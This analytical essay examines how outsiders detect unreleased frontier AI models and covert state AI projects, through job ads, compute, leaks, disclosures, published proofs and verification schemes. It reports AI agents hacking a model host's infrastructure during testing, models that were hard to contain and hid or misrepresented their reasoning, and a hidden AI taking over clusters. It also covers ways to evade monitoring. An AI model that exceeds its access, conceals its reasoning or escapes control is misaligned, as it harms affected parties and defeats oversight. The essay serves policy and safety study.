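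The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes a DeepSeek advertisement for a "Cybersecurity Special Project" whose engineers must be able to write exploit code, which takes advantage of software flaws. DeepSeek posted it about two months after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can find such flaws. The advertisement is good evidence that DeepSeek wanted an agent with these skills, but it does not show whether DeepSeek has succeeded. It is much weaker evidence of a plan to attack anyone, because companies that defend software need the same skills.

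Job advertisements can also help analysts who use satellite images, because the name of a city greatly narrows the area they must search. The Strategist found data centre and hardware procurement jobs in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, and Wu and colleagues noticed a DeepSeek data centre job in the same region. The two findings probably come from the same recruitment drive, so together they count as little more than one piece of evidence.

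Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements, listed on its page *Leading AI companies*, so an indiscreet one stays on record even if the company takes it down. But a company that wants to hide a project can reassign its own staff, approach people privately, or write an advertisement too vague to reveal anything. It could also easily post a misleading one.

### Departures, patents and travel

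Analysts can track researchers' moves between companies using public professional profiles and announcements. In August 2026, Zeki, a British data company, compiled such information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan reports that DeepMind was hiring about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic hired 22 for each one who left in 2025. A quarter of those who had left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic.

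Zeki also calculated that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in language models and related systems, because 19.2 per cent of the people leaving specialised in them, compared with 15.6 per cent of those joining. The specialists' share of the staff may have fallen, but these percentages do not show that their number did. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left over the whole year, then for every 100 departures it lost about 19 language-model specialists and gained about 31.

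Capability is even harder to infer from departures. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) treated their departures as a reason to doubt that Google could win the AI race, although it acknowledged that the simplest explanation might be money. In August Fortune (2026) judged that Google's models were not competitive with the best American ones. But on 28 October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. A company's next model depends partly on work that people did before they left, so departures may be a poor guide to what it releases in the following months.

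A group of specialists moving to one employer is better evidence of its plans than a single hire. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed John Jumper to Anthropic, so an outsider could reasonably suspect that Anthropic was planning more work in biology. The three moves are not independent evidence, though, because Adler and Pritzel may have gone mainly to keep working with Jumper.

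Patents are slower evidence because patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls about threefold each year, so it would fall about fivefold in that time. A company that wants to keep a method secret can also choose not to apply, and Scher notes that the US government can block the publication of patent applications that affect national security.

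Travel limits would also be ambiguous. A government might stop leading researchers from going abroad because it has a secret project to protect, or because it fears that foreign companies would recruit them or that they would reveal ordinary trade secrets. A limit on a few people in one speciality would be more informative than a rule for the whole industry. The absence of limits would be only weak evidence against a secret project, since Werner Heisenberg lectured abroad while running secret uranium research.

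### How few chips a new method needs

AI research is harder to detect than large-scale training because many new ideas need very little compute. Scher relies on Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which lists 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the calculations in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. Researchers developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s.

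Some of the examples are remarkably small. The table converts Barnett's hardware figures to H100s:

| Innovation | What it does | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into short pieces that a model can process | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Provides the basic design of modern language models | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central calculation without changing its result | 2.5 |
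| ZeRO (2020) | Divides the memory needed for training among many chips | 50 |

The Transformer, probably the most important idea on the list, came from experiments on a single machine whose eight older chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Even eight H100s draw only about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable" because no known method could reliably find all such clusters in the world.

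Barnett's figures probably understate the compute behind these ideas. They include only published experiments, and many others must have failed. They also leave out innovations at companies that keep their methods secret and improvements that developers make after a model's main training. But researchers short of compute could probably have developed the same ideas with less.

Barnett found that the hardware needed for a typical innovation roughly doubled in capacity each year, and calculated that the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if the trend continued. Even a cluster of that size would be hard to pick out in satellite images.

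Testing an idea at scale is harder to hide. Scher cites AI developers who say that many ideas work well in small experiments but poorly in large models, and research showing that the benefits of several important innovations depend on how much compute a developer uses. A secret group with eight chips might therefore have a promising idea without knowing whether it would improve a leading model. Testing it would require a much larger cluster, which outsiders would be more likely to notice. An established AI company could run the test more easily, using chips it is already known to have.

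### Headcount and automated research

Scher's estimates of the number of people whose work matters to leading AI models range from thousands to tens of millions. The low figure includes only technical staff at the leading companies, while the high one includes all software engineers and everyone at AI chip companies. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate. Zeki's count of 20,900 at ten companies fits this, although it may be too low because it relies on public information.

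An intelligence agency could keep track of a population of that size, but it would have to notice a small fraction of them changing what they do. The German lecture lists were useful only for detecting a large project, and an AI project can be small. DeepSeek became internationally prominent with fewer than 200 employees, according to The Strategist. Two hundred people is about 1 per cent of the number in Zeki's data. A company could assign that many researchers to a secret project without changing their employer, job title or home address.

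Automation makes headcount an even weaker sign. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* describes an experiment in which researchers submitted AI-generated papers to a workshop at a major conference, with the organisers' cooperation, and withdrew them after review. Leading companies are trying to automate much more of their research. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that existing tools were too imprecise to show how close they were to doing so.

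Scher expects AI systems to do most AI research eventually, and points out that they are easy to copy and much harder to detect than people. A project that once needed 200 researchers might then need 20 people and many copies of a model, so it would have fewer people to recruit and fewer people who might reveal it.

Hiring figures would also become harder to interpret. In March 2026 research accounted for only 12 per cent of Anthropic's open positions and 7 per cent of OpenAI's, largely because both companies were recruiting many salespeople. If the number of research vacancies also fell, an outsider could not tell whether a company was doing less research or had automated more of it. The automated researchers would need chips, so compute would become the main physical sign of the work. But running an AI model takes far fewer chips than training a leading one, and a company could use chips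 it already rents to serve its customers.

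## How unreleased AI models became known in 2026

In 2026 outsiders learned of several models that Anthropic and OpenAI had trained but not released. The sources were a website error, company statements, employees who talked to a reporter, and mathematical results that the companies published. Chip counts, satellite images and job advertisements played little or no part.

### A proposal from 2016

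On 28 July 2016, when OpenAI was less than eight months old, three of its leaders suggested looking for secret AI systems by their effects. *Special projects* (Sutskever, Amodei and Altman, 2016) listed four problems for machine learning experts to work on, the first of which was to detect whether someone was using a covert breakthrough AI system in the world. The three leaders expected an undisclosed breakthrough to become more likely as more organisations did AI research, and proposed watching the news, financial markets and online games for signs of one. Altman now runs OpenAI and Amodei runs Anthropic.

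Effects such as trading profits or game wins are better evidence of capability than buildings, because a weak system cannot produce them. But the owner has to use the system where others can see the results, and observers have to rule out other causes, such as luck. If 10,000 traders each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about ten will beat it ten years in a row. An owner who wanted to stay hidden could also trade small sums through many accounts or lose some games on purpose.

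The closest thing to an indirect signature of an unreleased model in 2026 was an accident. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that during testing, OpenAI's agents hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A victim can notice such a break-in, but may find it hard to tell an unreleased model from a skilled group of human hackers.

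### The exposure of Claude Mythos

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest public model at the time. By late March, the company had trained a stronger one, and a small group of customers was testing it. The public found out because Anthropic's blog software made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting, and staff had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two security researchers separately found the files, which included a draft blog post announcing Claude Mythos.

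| Date in 2026 | Event | What the public could know |
|---|---|---|
| Before 26 March | Anthropic trains Mythos and gives some customers early access | Nothing specific |
| 26 March | Fortune reviews the exposed draft and alerts Anthropic, which closes access to the files | The model's name, its completed training, its claimed strengths, and a cautious release plan |
| Later on 26 March | Anthropic confirms that it is testing a new model and calls it "a step change" | That the model exists and outsiders are using it |
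| April | Anthropic releases Mythos to a limited group of organisations | What Anthropic and those organisations choose to report |

The draft was good evidence of the model's existence and stage of development. It had headings and a publication date, as a planned announcement would, and Anthropic confirmed the main point within hours. The company had little reason to invent a model, because its customers would know it did not exist. The draft also gave some indication of scale, since it placed Mythos in a new tier that was larger than Opus and more expensive to run. It did not show how many chips or people Anthropic had used to make the model.

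The claims about capability needed more caution. Anthropic wrote that Mythos was the most powerful model it had ever developed, but a company would write that about almost any new flagship. Its claim that Mythos was far ahead of every other model in cybersecurity was more specific and easier for early users to contradict. Anthropic's reluctance to release Mythos widely also seemed to support this claim, since delay costs money. However, a commentator in *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* pointed out that the model's high running cost was also holding back a general release, and thought it "too early to update any forecasts".

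The available estimates of chips, power and hiring do not appear to have pointed to Mythos. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 showed that the company had enough to train a very large model, but several rivals also had enough, and Epoch AI published the figure only in September 2026. Denain and Hutcheson had read Anthropic's job advertisements a few weeks before the leak, but a company can finish training a model without advertising a job.

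Even without this evidence, an outsider could have guessed that Anthropic had an unreleased model, because a leading developer nearly always has its next one in testing. It was much harder to guess that this one would be an unusually large improvement.

### Astra and Model 2

OpenAI revealed its next model, Astra, before releasing it. On 1 August Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that OpenAI had credited "an internal version of Astra" with solving ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Later that month OpenAI told Axios that it was slowing Astra's release. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company had found that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks.

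In mid-August Anthropic disclosed a model that it did not intend to sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* summarises the company's risk report, which describes "Model 2" as noticeably better than its other models at many internal tasks. The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, AI agent work and generating data.

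Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it does not plan to release. If so, the existence of one more unreleased model is weak evidence of a lead, and the disclosure's comparison with Mythos is more informative. But Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, and an outsider with all the test scores would have had the same difficulty.

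Model 2 would also have been almost impossible to notice from outside. Staff who switch from one model to another of similar size can use the same chips and roughly the same electricity. Better internal tools might eventually lead to better products, but customers could not tell whether the improvements came from Model 2, new ideas or more compute.

### What the law requires

Some laws require developers to report on internal models, but mostly to officials. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of these models, normally every three months. The act exempts the summaries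 from public-records requests.

These developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage risks from internal use, but it need not name any model. The act requires a public report on a new model only when the developer makes it available to others. The act therefore does not appear to have required Anthropic to tell the public about Model 2.

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches a set amount of training compute. Most of the developer's duties concern models it places on the European market. It is less clear how far they extend to a model used only inside the company, although a recital to the act states that the most powerful models should always be subject to them. The United States has no federal statute that imposes a general duty to disclose internal models.

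Legal duties like these could give a regulator a list, seen only within government, of unreleased models. They depend on honest reporting, because an official who receives a summary cannot easily discover a model the company left out.

### The employees' warning in November

On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. Mills reports that both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. According to these sources, staff had found the models difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.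 Mills adds that the models did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

The story came from two dozen sources at two companies, so it is unlikely that one person invented or misunderstood it. But their accounts can't be treated as independent, because colleagues may have seen the same test results or heard about them from one another. Many sources feared that executives would put profit before safety, which gave them a reason to speak and possibly to emphasise the most alarming tests. They also risked losing their jobs by speaking, so they probably took the danger seriously.

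In their replies, the companies did not dispute that the models existed. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The lack of a denial is only weak evidence that the models existed, because companies often avoid discussing unreleased products.

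The report is good evidence that both companies had unreleased models considerably better than their public ones. Mills gives no model names, test scores or training dates, so it is weak evidence of how much better they were. It also does little to help outsiders compare Anthropic's unreleased models with OpenAI's.

### Published results as evidence of capability

Some evidence about the hidden models came from published results rather than descriptions by staff. In October both companies published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with *n* true-or-false variables, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where *c* is some fixed number above zero.

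OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and the file name of its paper gives the previous day's date. Anthropic posted *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) on 27 October. The paper states that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input. Anthropic therefore had a major discovery for 11 days before the public knew about it.

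The papers are strong evidence that the companies had models capable of original research at a very high level. The question had been open since 1999, so no model could have copied the answer. Both companies also supplied versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so outsiders can confirm the mathematics without trusting either company. However, they cannot tell from a proof when it was found or whether humans helped.

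A published result shows the least a model can do, but not the most it can do or how often it succeeds. On the night of 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that the AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it received, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700. A reader of the manuscripts alone might have thought the AI could solve nearly anything. In August, Willison had noticed that OpenAI put the cost of each of its ten solutions at less than $2,000 but did not give the number of failed attempts.

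The amount of computing also matters, since a weaker model may get a result by trying for longer. Companies often report it in output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates. Willison calculated that 300 billion of them would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is $50 per million. The table applies that price to four results to put them on one scale (the companies' real costs are unknown):

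| Result in 2026 | Developer | Output tokens | Cost at $50 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Anthropic | 14 million | $700 |
| New bound related to the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic | 31 million | $1,550 |
| Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic | 6 billion | $300,000 |
| Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow | OpenAI | 130 billion | $6.5 million |

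The refutation at the top is the most impressive for the number of tokens it used, although the reported 14 million may leave out failed attempts. The Fermat proof is much weaker evidence of a hidden lead, because mathematicians already had a proof and the agents were translating it into a form that Lean could check. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Anthropic describes the internal model it used as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, so the result came from billions of tokens and good organisation more than from an exceptional secret model.

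Repeated attempts at one problem can give some idea of progress. In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude, asked to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, had tried 650 ideas without success. A second attempt with about 60 subagents, copies of the model working in parallel, produced the new bound but not a proof. By the November report, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version to prove the hypothesis. The models had probably improved in between, but the mathematician may also have guided the work better or used far more compute.

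A better test would give a public model and a hidden one the same new problems and the same number of tokens. Outsiders can test only the public model. They could give it a problem that a hidden model had solved, but they would first have to make sure that the public model had not learned the answer in training and could not look it up.

If two companies publish the same discovery a day apart, neither may have had much of a lead, or one may have heard what the other was doing. Anthropic described the two refutations as independent, but news had passed between the companies before. According to a statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI began work on the Navier–Stokes problem on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later connected with an Anthropic employee and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. Its agents reached a solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first ones started.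 Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that mathematicians had been spreading rumours about the proof's origins and that OpenAI denied all allegations.

Even a vague rumour can help rival researchers learn which problem may now be within reach. Soviet physicists gained a similar advantage from knowing that an atomic bomb was possible. OpenAI did not need to know the size of Anthropic's model to decide that the problem was worth several million dollars of computing.

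If either company had kept its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis secret, the monitoring proposed in 2016 would not have found it. The new algorithm is faster in theory than any the hypothesis allowed, but Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory. Using it would not solve practical problems any faster, so no market price or computer game would reveal the discovery. A model that can find such algorithms may well have other skills with visible effects, but its owner can choose where to use them.

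### Inferred, leaked or volunteered

None of the main cases began with an outsider combining indirect evidence to identify a hidden model:

| Case in 2026 | How the public learned of it | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, March | Leaked by accident, then confirmed | The compute and staff behind it |
| Astra, August | Volunteered | How dangerous its cyber skills were |
| Model 2, August | Volunteered | Its size and measurable abilities |
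| Research models behind the proofs, August to November | Volunteered | Failures, and abilities outside mathematics |
| Unnamed stronger models, November | Leaked by employees | Their number and the size of the lead |

People made inferences afterwards, using the disclosures and proofs to judge how far ahead the companies were. Even then, the best material came from the companies themselves, which decided which proofs to publish and when. They could have left out the name Astra or called Model 2 an ordinary research tool.

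These cases cannot show how many other models stayed secret, because none of the five disclosures, four from the companies and one from their employees, came with a list of everything the companies trained. Five known models would imply a total of ten important unreleased models if outsiders learn of half of them, and 100 if they learn of one in twenty. Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling has the same weakness.

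The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Companies have reasons to talk about models they plan to sell, models that impress people and models that support a safety warning, while employees are most likely to talk about models that frighten them. A useful model that alarmed nobody and gave its owner a quiet advantage would be much less likely to appear in the table.

Ecologists sometimes estimate the number of animals they have not seen by comparing two separate searches. In principle the method could work for AI models, but it requires independent searches, and those in 2026 were not independent. Anthropic confirmed Mythos because Fortune had found the draft. The employees who spoke to Axios also did not name their models, so outsiders cannot tell whether Model 2 was among them. With suitable data, the calculation would be simple. If reporters found six hidden models and companies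 independently disclosed five, with three on both lists, the reporters would have found 60 per cent of the disclosed models. If their six were also 60 per cent of all hidden models, that would suggest a total of ten.

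## Would a covert state AI project be found

Most of the unreleased models of 2026 became known because the companies that made them disclosed them. A government building AI in secret would disclose less. It could buy chips through front companies, install them at a military site and forbid its researchers to discuss their work. Rivals would then have to combine weak signs from several sources to detect the project. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, includes the most detailed public attempt to estimate how much a state could hide.

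### A hidden project under Plan A

The scenario recommends, rather than forecasts, a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote a little of the scenario, summarises the checks. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips by using customer records and locating the largest data centres, then move them to licensed sites where each side's auditors can install monitoring equipment. That equipment would need another year or two of development.

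A government that saw such an agreement coming could divert chips beforehand. The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts doing so a year before the agreement, and that both China's diversion and America's enforcement are competent. It estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

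The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is about 1.5 million before allowing for the chance of detection. In one branch, a Chinese project has about 500,000, or 0.25 per cent of the total. Astral Codex Ten gives the hidden share as 1.5 per cent, which is close to the top of the interval and is therefore a bad case rather than the expected one.

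By comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for about 5 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The agreement would shrink that share, but the world would have ten times as many H100-equivalents by then, so the number of hidden H100-equivalents could still be larger than today's.

Plan A also makes the observers' task simpler. Any large undeclared cluster would break the agreement, so they would need to establish only that it existed and roughly how big it was, not what it was computing.

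### Why the hidden project might be slow

Plan A predicts that such a project would progress slowly, mainly because it would have so little compute. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario go to AI research and development, which gives the open projects 200 times as much research compute as a hidden one with 500,000. The hidden project would also struggle to get more chips, because auditors would track each new chip from the factory. Because it could still learn new methods from spies or publications, the plan aims to improve AI mainly by adding compute and tries to hold back algorithmic progress.

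Without an agreement, companies in the scenario reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, in about 2031. If they pause in 2030, the hidden project appears to need until about 2044. A puzzled reader of the branch asked why one year's work should take more than ten, and one of the scenario's authors cited the difference in compute.

That difference alone would justify a much longer delay, since a project with one two-hundredth of the compute would need 200 years to do one year's calculations. Better methods must account for the shorter delay. In a simple model, a hidden project whose methods become 25 per cent more efficient each year needs about 17 years to do the equivalent of those 200 years of work. It needs about 11 years if efficiency grows by 50 per cent a year, and about seven if it doubles every year. The supplement's own model is more detailed. The project's arrival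 date therefore depends heavily on a rate of improvement that nobody outside it could observe.

Chips also wear out, and a commenter who believed that most fail within about five years asked whether the analysis allowed for this. If a fifth failed every year and the owner could not replace them, 500,000 chips would fall to about 164,000 after five years and 54,000 after ten. The owner could store spares or run the chips more gently, but either would leave less compute for research.

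The same commenter doubted that a better model alone would give its owner a decisive advantage. To gain military power, the owner would probably have to build robots, factories and more chips, which rivals could see and bomb. But the commenter thought Plan A was vulnerable because a world following the plan would already contain huge computing clusters and many robots that a hidden AI could take over.

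The AI Futures Project says its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain. The interval covers only what China could hide by the start of the agreement, not the chance of discovery later. The author who explained the timetable thought others would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, but was more confident about 2040. By then, the scenario assumes reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI without exposing its owner's secrets.

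### The same project without an agreement

As of December 2026, the United States and China have no such agreement, do not inspect each other's data centres and keep no joint register of chips. Epoch AI has to estimate smuggling from indictments and press reports. The AI Futures Project's percentages therefore do not apply to a project started today, which could keep adding chips for years.

Such an agreement may never exist. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the scenario's authors individually give Plan A only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. They also estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

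Without an agreement, a government also has less reason to hide the data centre itself. It can build a large one openly, call it a commercial cloud facility and conceal only the model it trains there.

### Combining several chances of detection

Suppose a rival has several independent ways of finding a hidden project, and method *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of succeeding. The project stays hidden only if they all fail, so:

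P(found) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose, as an invented example, that in any year a rival has a 10 per cent chance of finding a covert AI project through chip records, 5 per cent through satellite images and electricity data, 5 per cent through intercepted communications, and 10 per cent through someone who talks. The chance that all four methods fail is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 73 per cent, so the rival has a 27 per cent chance of finding the project that year. If the chances in each year are independent of those in earlier years, the project has about a 21 per cent chance (0.73⁵) of staying hidden for five years, and the four weak methods together have a 79 per cent chance of finding it in that time.

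Later years may not bring new chances of detection. If the owner bought all the chips before the first year, searching the same sales records again will add little. A site that looked like a warehouse in satellite images in the first year will probably still look like one in the fifth. The second row of the table therefore gives chip records and satellite images only one chance each, while communications and people offer new chances every year.

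A blind spot shared by several methods lowers the chance of detection more. Dual-use cover protected Biopreparat from detection through both satellite images and purchase records, and analysts who had ruled out calutrons could misread Iraq's power supply as well as its imports. The third row adds a 30 per cent chance that the owner has found a disguise that defeats all four methods, such as placing the project inside an agency whose secrecy, staff and electricity use rivals think they already understand.

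| Assumption | Found within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fresh, independent chances every year | 27% | 79% | 96% |
| Chip records and images give only one chance each | 27% | 61% | 82% |
| As above, with a 30% chance of a shared blind spot | 19% | 43% | 58% |

Because of the blind spot, the chance of finding the project can never exceed 70 per cent, however long the rival searches. The blind spot also makes an unsuccessful search weaker evidence that no project exists. An observer who starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a project exists, and finds nothing for ten years, should lower those odds to about 1 to 92 on the first row's assumptions but only to about 1 to 9 on the third's.

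The rule can also underestimate the chance of detection, because a finding from one method may guide the use of another. In 1949, the discovery of radioactivity on a single filter led to 92 more flights. Similarly, a customs record that names a town could raise the chance that satellite analysts will recognise a building there.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each of the four methods has a 5 per cent chance per year of wrongly pointing to a project in an innocent country, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Adding methods without a way to check their results would therefore produce more accusations as well as more discoveries. This is one reason the AI Futures Project's condition of "unambiguous evidence" matters. The United States might suspect a project for years without being able to prove it.

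### Better chips, better algorithms and smaller sites

Epoch AI argues that data centres drawing a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) are hard to keep secret. Satellite evidence supports this, at least for their existence and size. It is less clear whether a hidden project would need that much power.

A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 1,050 megawatts of IT power if it got the same compute per megawatt as Huawei's site at Horinger. It would need about 360 megawatts if it matched Google's newest building in Omaha, and about 100 if it matched what Epoch AI expects there in 2028. The state could divide those 100 megawatts among ten sites, each at or below the size where Koopmanschap and Barten think detection becomes unreliable. Training one model across all ten would be slower and more complicated, but developers are getting better at it. A state that could get only older or less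 efficient chips would have to hide a much bigger site.

Critics of Plan A worry more about algorithms. RAND, an American research organisation, reports that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a task that needs 640,000 H100-equivalents now would need 80,000 in two years, about as many as Horinger has, and 10,000 in four years. One commenter thought researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict publication.

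A participant in the same discussion estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If that is right, a small hidden project could not find most improvements by itself and might benefit little from those it copied. This is one person's estimate, but it fits the evidence that many ideas work in small experiments and then disappoint in large models.

Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress by regulating research and requiring companies to publish their methods, which gives them less reason to invest in new ones. Publication would also give those methods to any hidden project. Another critic doubted that regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two. Doubling the halving time to 16 months would provide a useful but temporary delay, with the compute needed falling from 640,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents in eight years instead of four.

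The same critic proposed dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, since governments can control machines more easily than ideas. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. But he pointed out that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter more if nobody else were building AI. Under Plan A, the open projects would keep growing and surpass it.

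Both sides are right, but about different periods. Size is a strong sign of a covert project while leading models need hundreds of thousands of chips, but it becomes a weak one if a dangerous model needs only a few thousand. Astral Codex Ten accepts that verifiable agreements would become impossible once university-grade hardware was enough to build such a model, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

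### What informants and inspectors add

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of checks for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices outside them to record network traffic or power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Satellite images and public information only supplement these six, because Baker and colleagues consider them less robust.

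The technical layers are best at checking declared data centres. A power meter at a licensed site cannot detect chips that never arrived there. Chips that report their own location could help, but an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its reports. Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden data centres, partly because a search may fail and developers may spread training across many sites. Tracking would help least with chips that a state had diverted before tracking began.

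Informants can reveal a site that has no visible signature, as Vladimir Pasechnik did for the Soviet biological weapons programme. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their value depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are. If each of 200 staff had one chance in 1,000 of talking in any year, the combination rule gives a 63 per cent chance that at least one would talk within five years. With 20 staff, the chance would be under 10 per cent. Real employees would not act independently, since a government would choose loyal ones and could threaten them all. It could also employ fewer people by automating research.

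Intelligence agencies may come to rely more on informants, though they would still need to check what informants report. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but also flood the world with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important.

If a satellite image suggests a hidden cluster, inspectors can visit and quickly establish whether the building is an AI data centre, a crypto mine or a cold store. This would remove many of the false alarms that extra monitoring creates. A guilty government may refuse entry or move the equipment, as Iraq did in 1991, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the parties could agree in advance to treat a refusal as a sign of a violation. Refusing would then have much more serious consequences than it does for a country that has promised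 nothing.

The six layers do not yet form a working system. Baker and colleagues expect that owners could get round the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress on them. The personnel layers are available sooner, but nobody knows how effective they would be against a determined state.

### Three inspections or seven

Even a good detection system could miss a covert project, and governments would have to decide how much of that risk they could accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections of suspicious tremors (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

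Science could not settle the difference, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 ambiguous tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 6 per cent chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 14 per cent chance with seven. Experts could raise both percentages by choosing sites better, but they could not calculate what chance of being caught would deter a cheat, or how much harm one undetected test would do. Daley describes both numbers of inspections as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

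The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on a complete ban. Banning underground tests would have required inspections, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban them.

Either side of such a dispute could use technical arguments. For example, a country might muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a test ban stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the deception would be. Daley expects similar arguments about AI, where opponents of an agreement could cite every imaginable hidden data centre as proof that it could not be verified.

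Asking for more inspections can increase doubt as well as reduce it, because inspectors also learn things unrelated to the agreement. To check a training run, they might want chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work, which could reveal military projects or a company's most valuable methods. A government that fears spying will restrict access, its rival will then have more doubts and ask for more access, and the first government will become more afraid. AI can make this worse by extracting secrets from data that once seemed harmless. Daley recommends monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information, and joint tests of what these systems can detect and leak. Scientists spent two decades on comparable work for the later nuclear test ban treaty, a pace far too slow for AI.

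Governments would also have to agree on how soon they needed to know. Daley points out that finding a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model gives the other side information but no warning. On the most favourable assumptions in the table, observers have a 79 per cent chance of finding the project within five years. If the project needs only two years to produce a dangerous model, their chance of finding it in time is 47 per cent.
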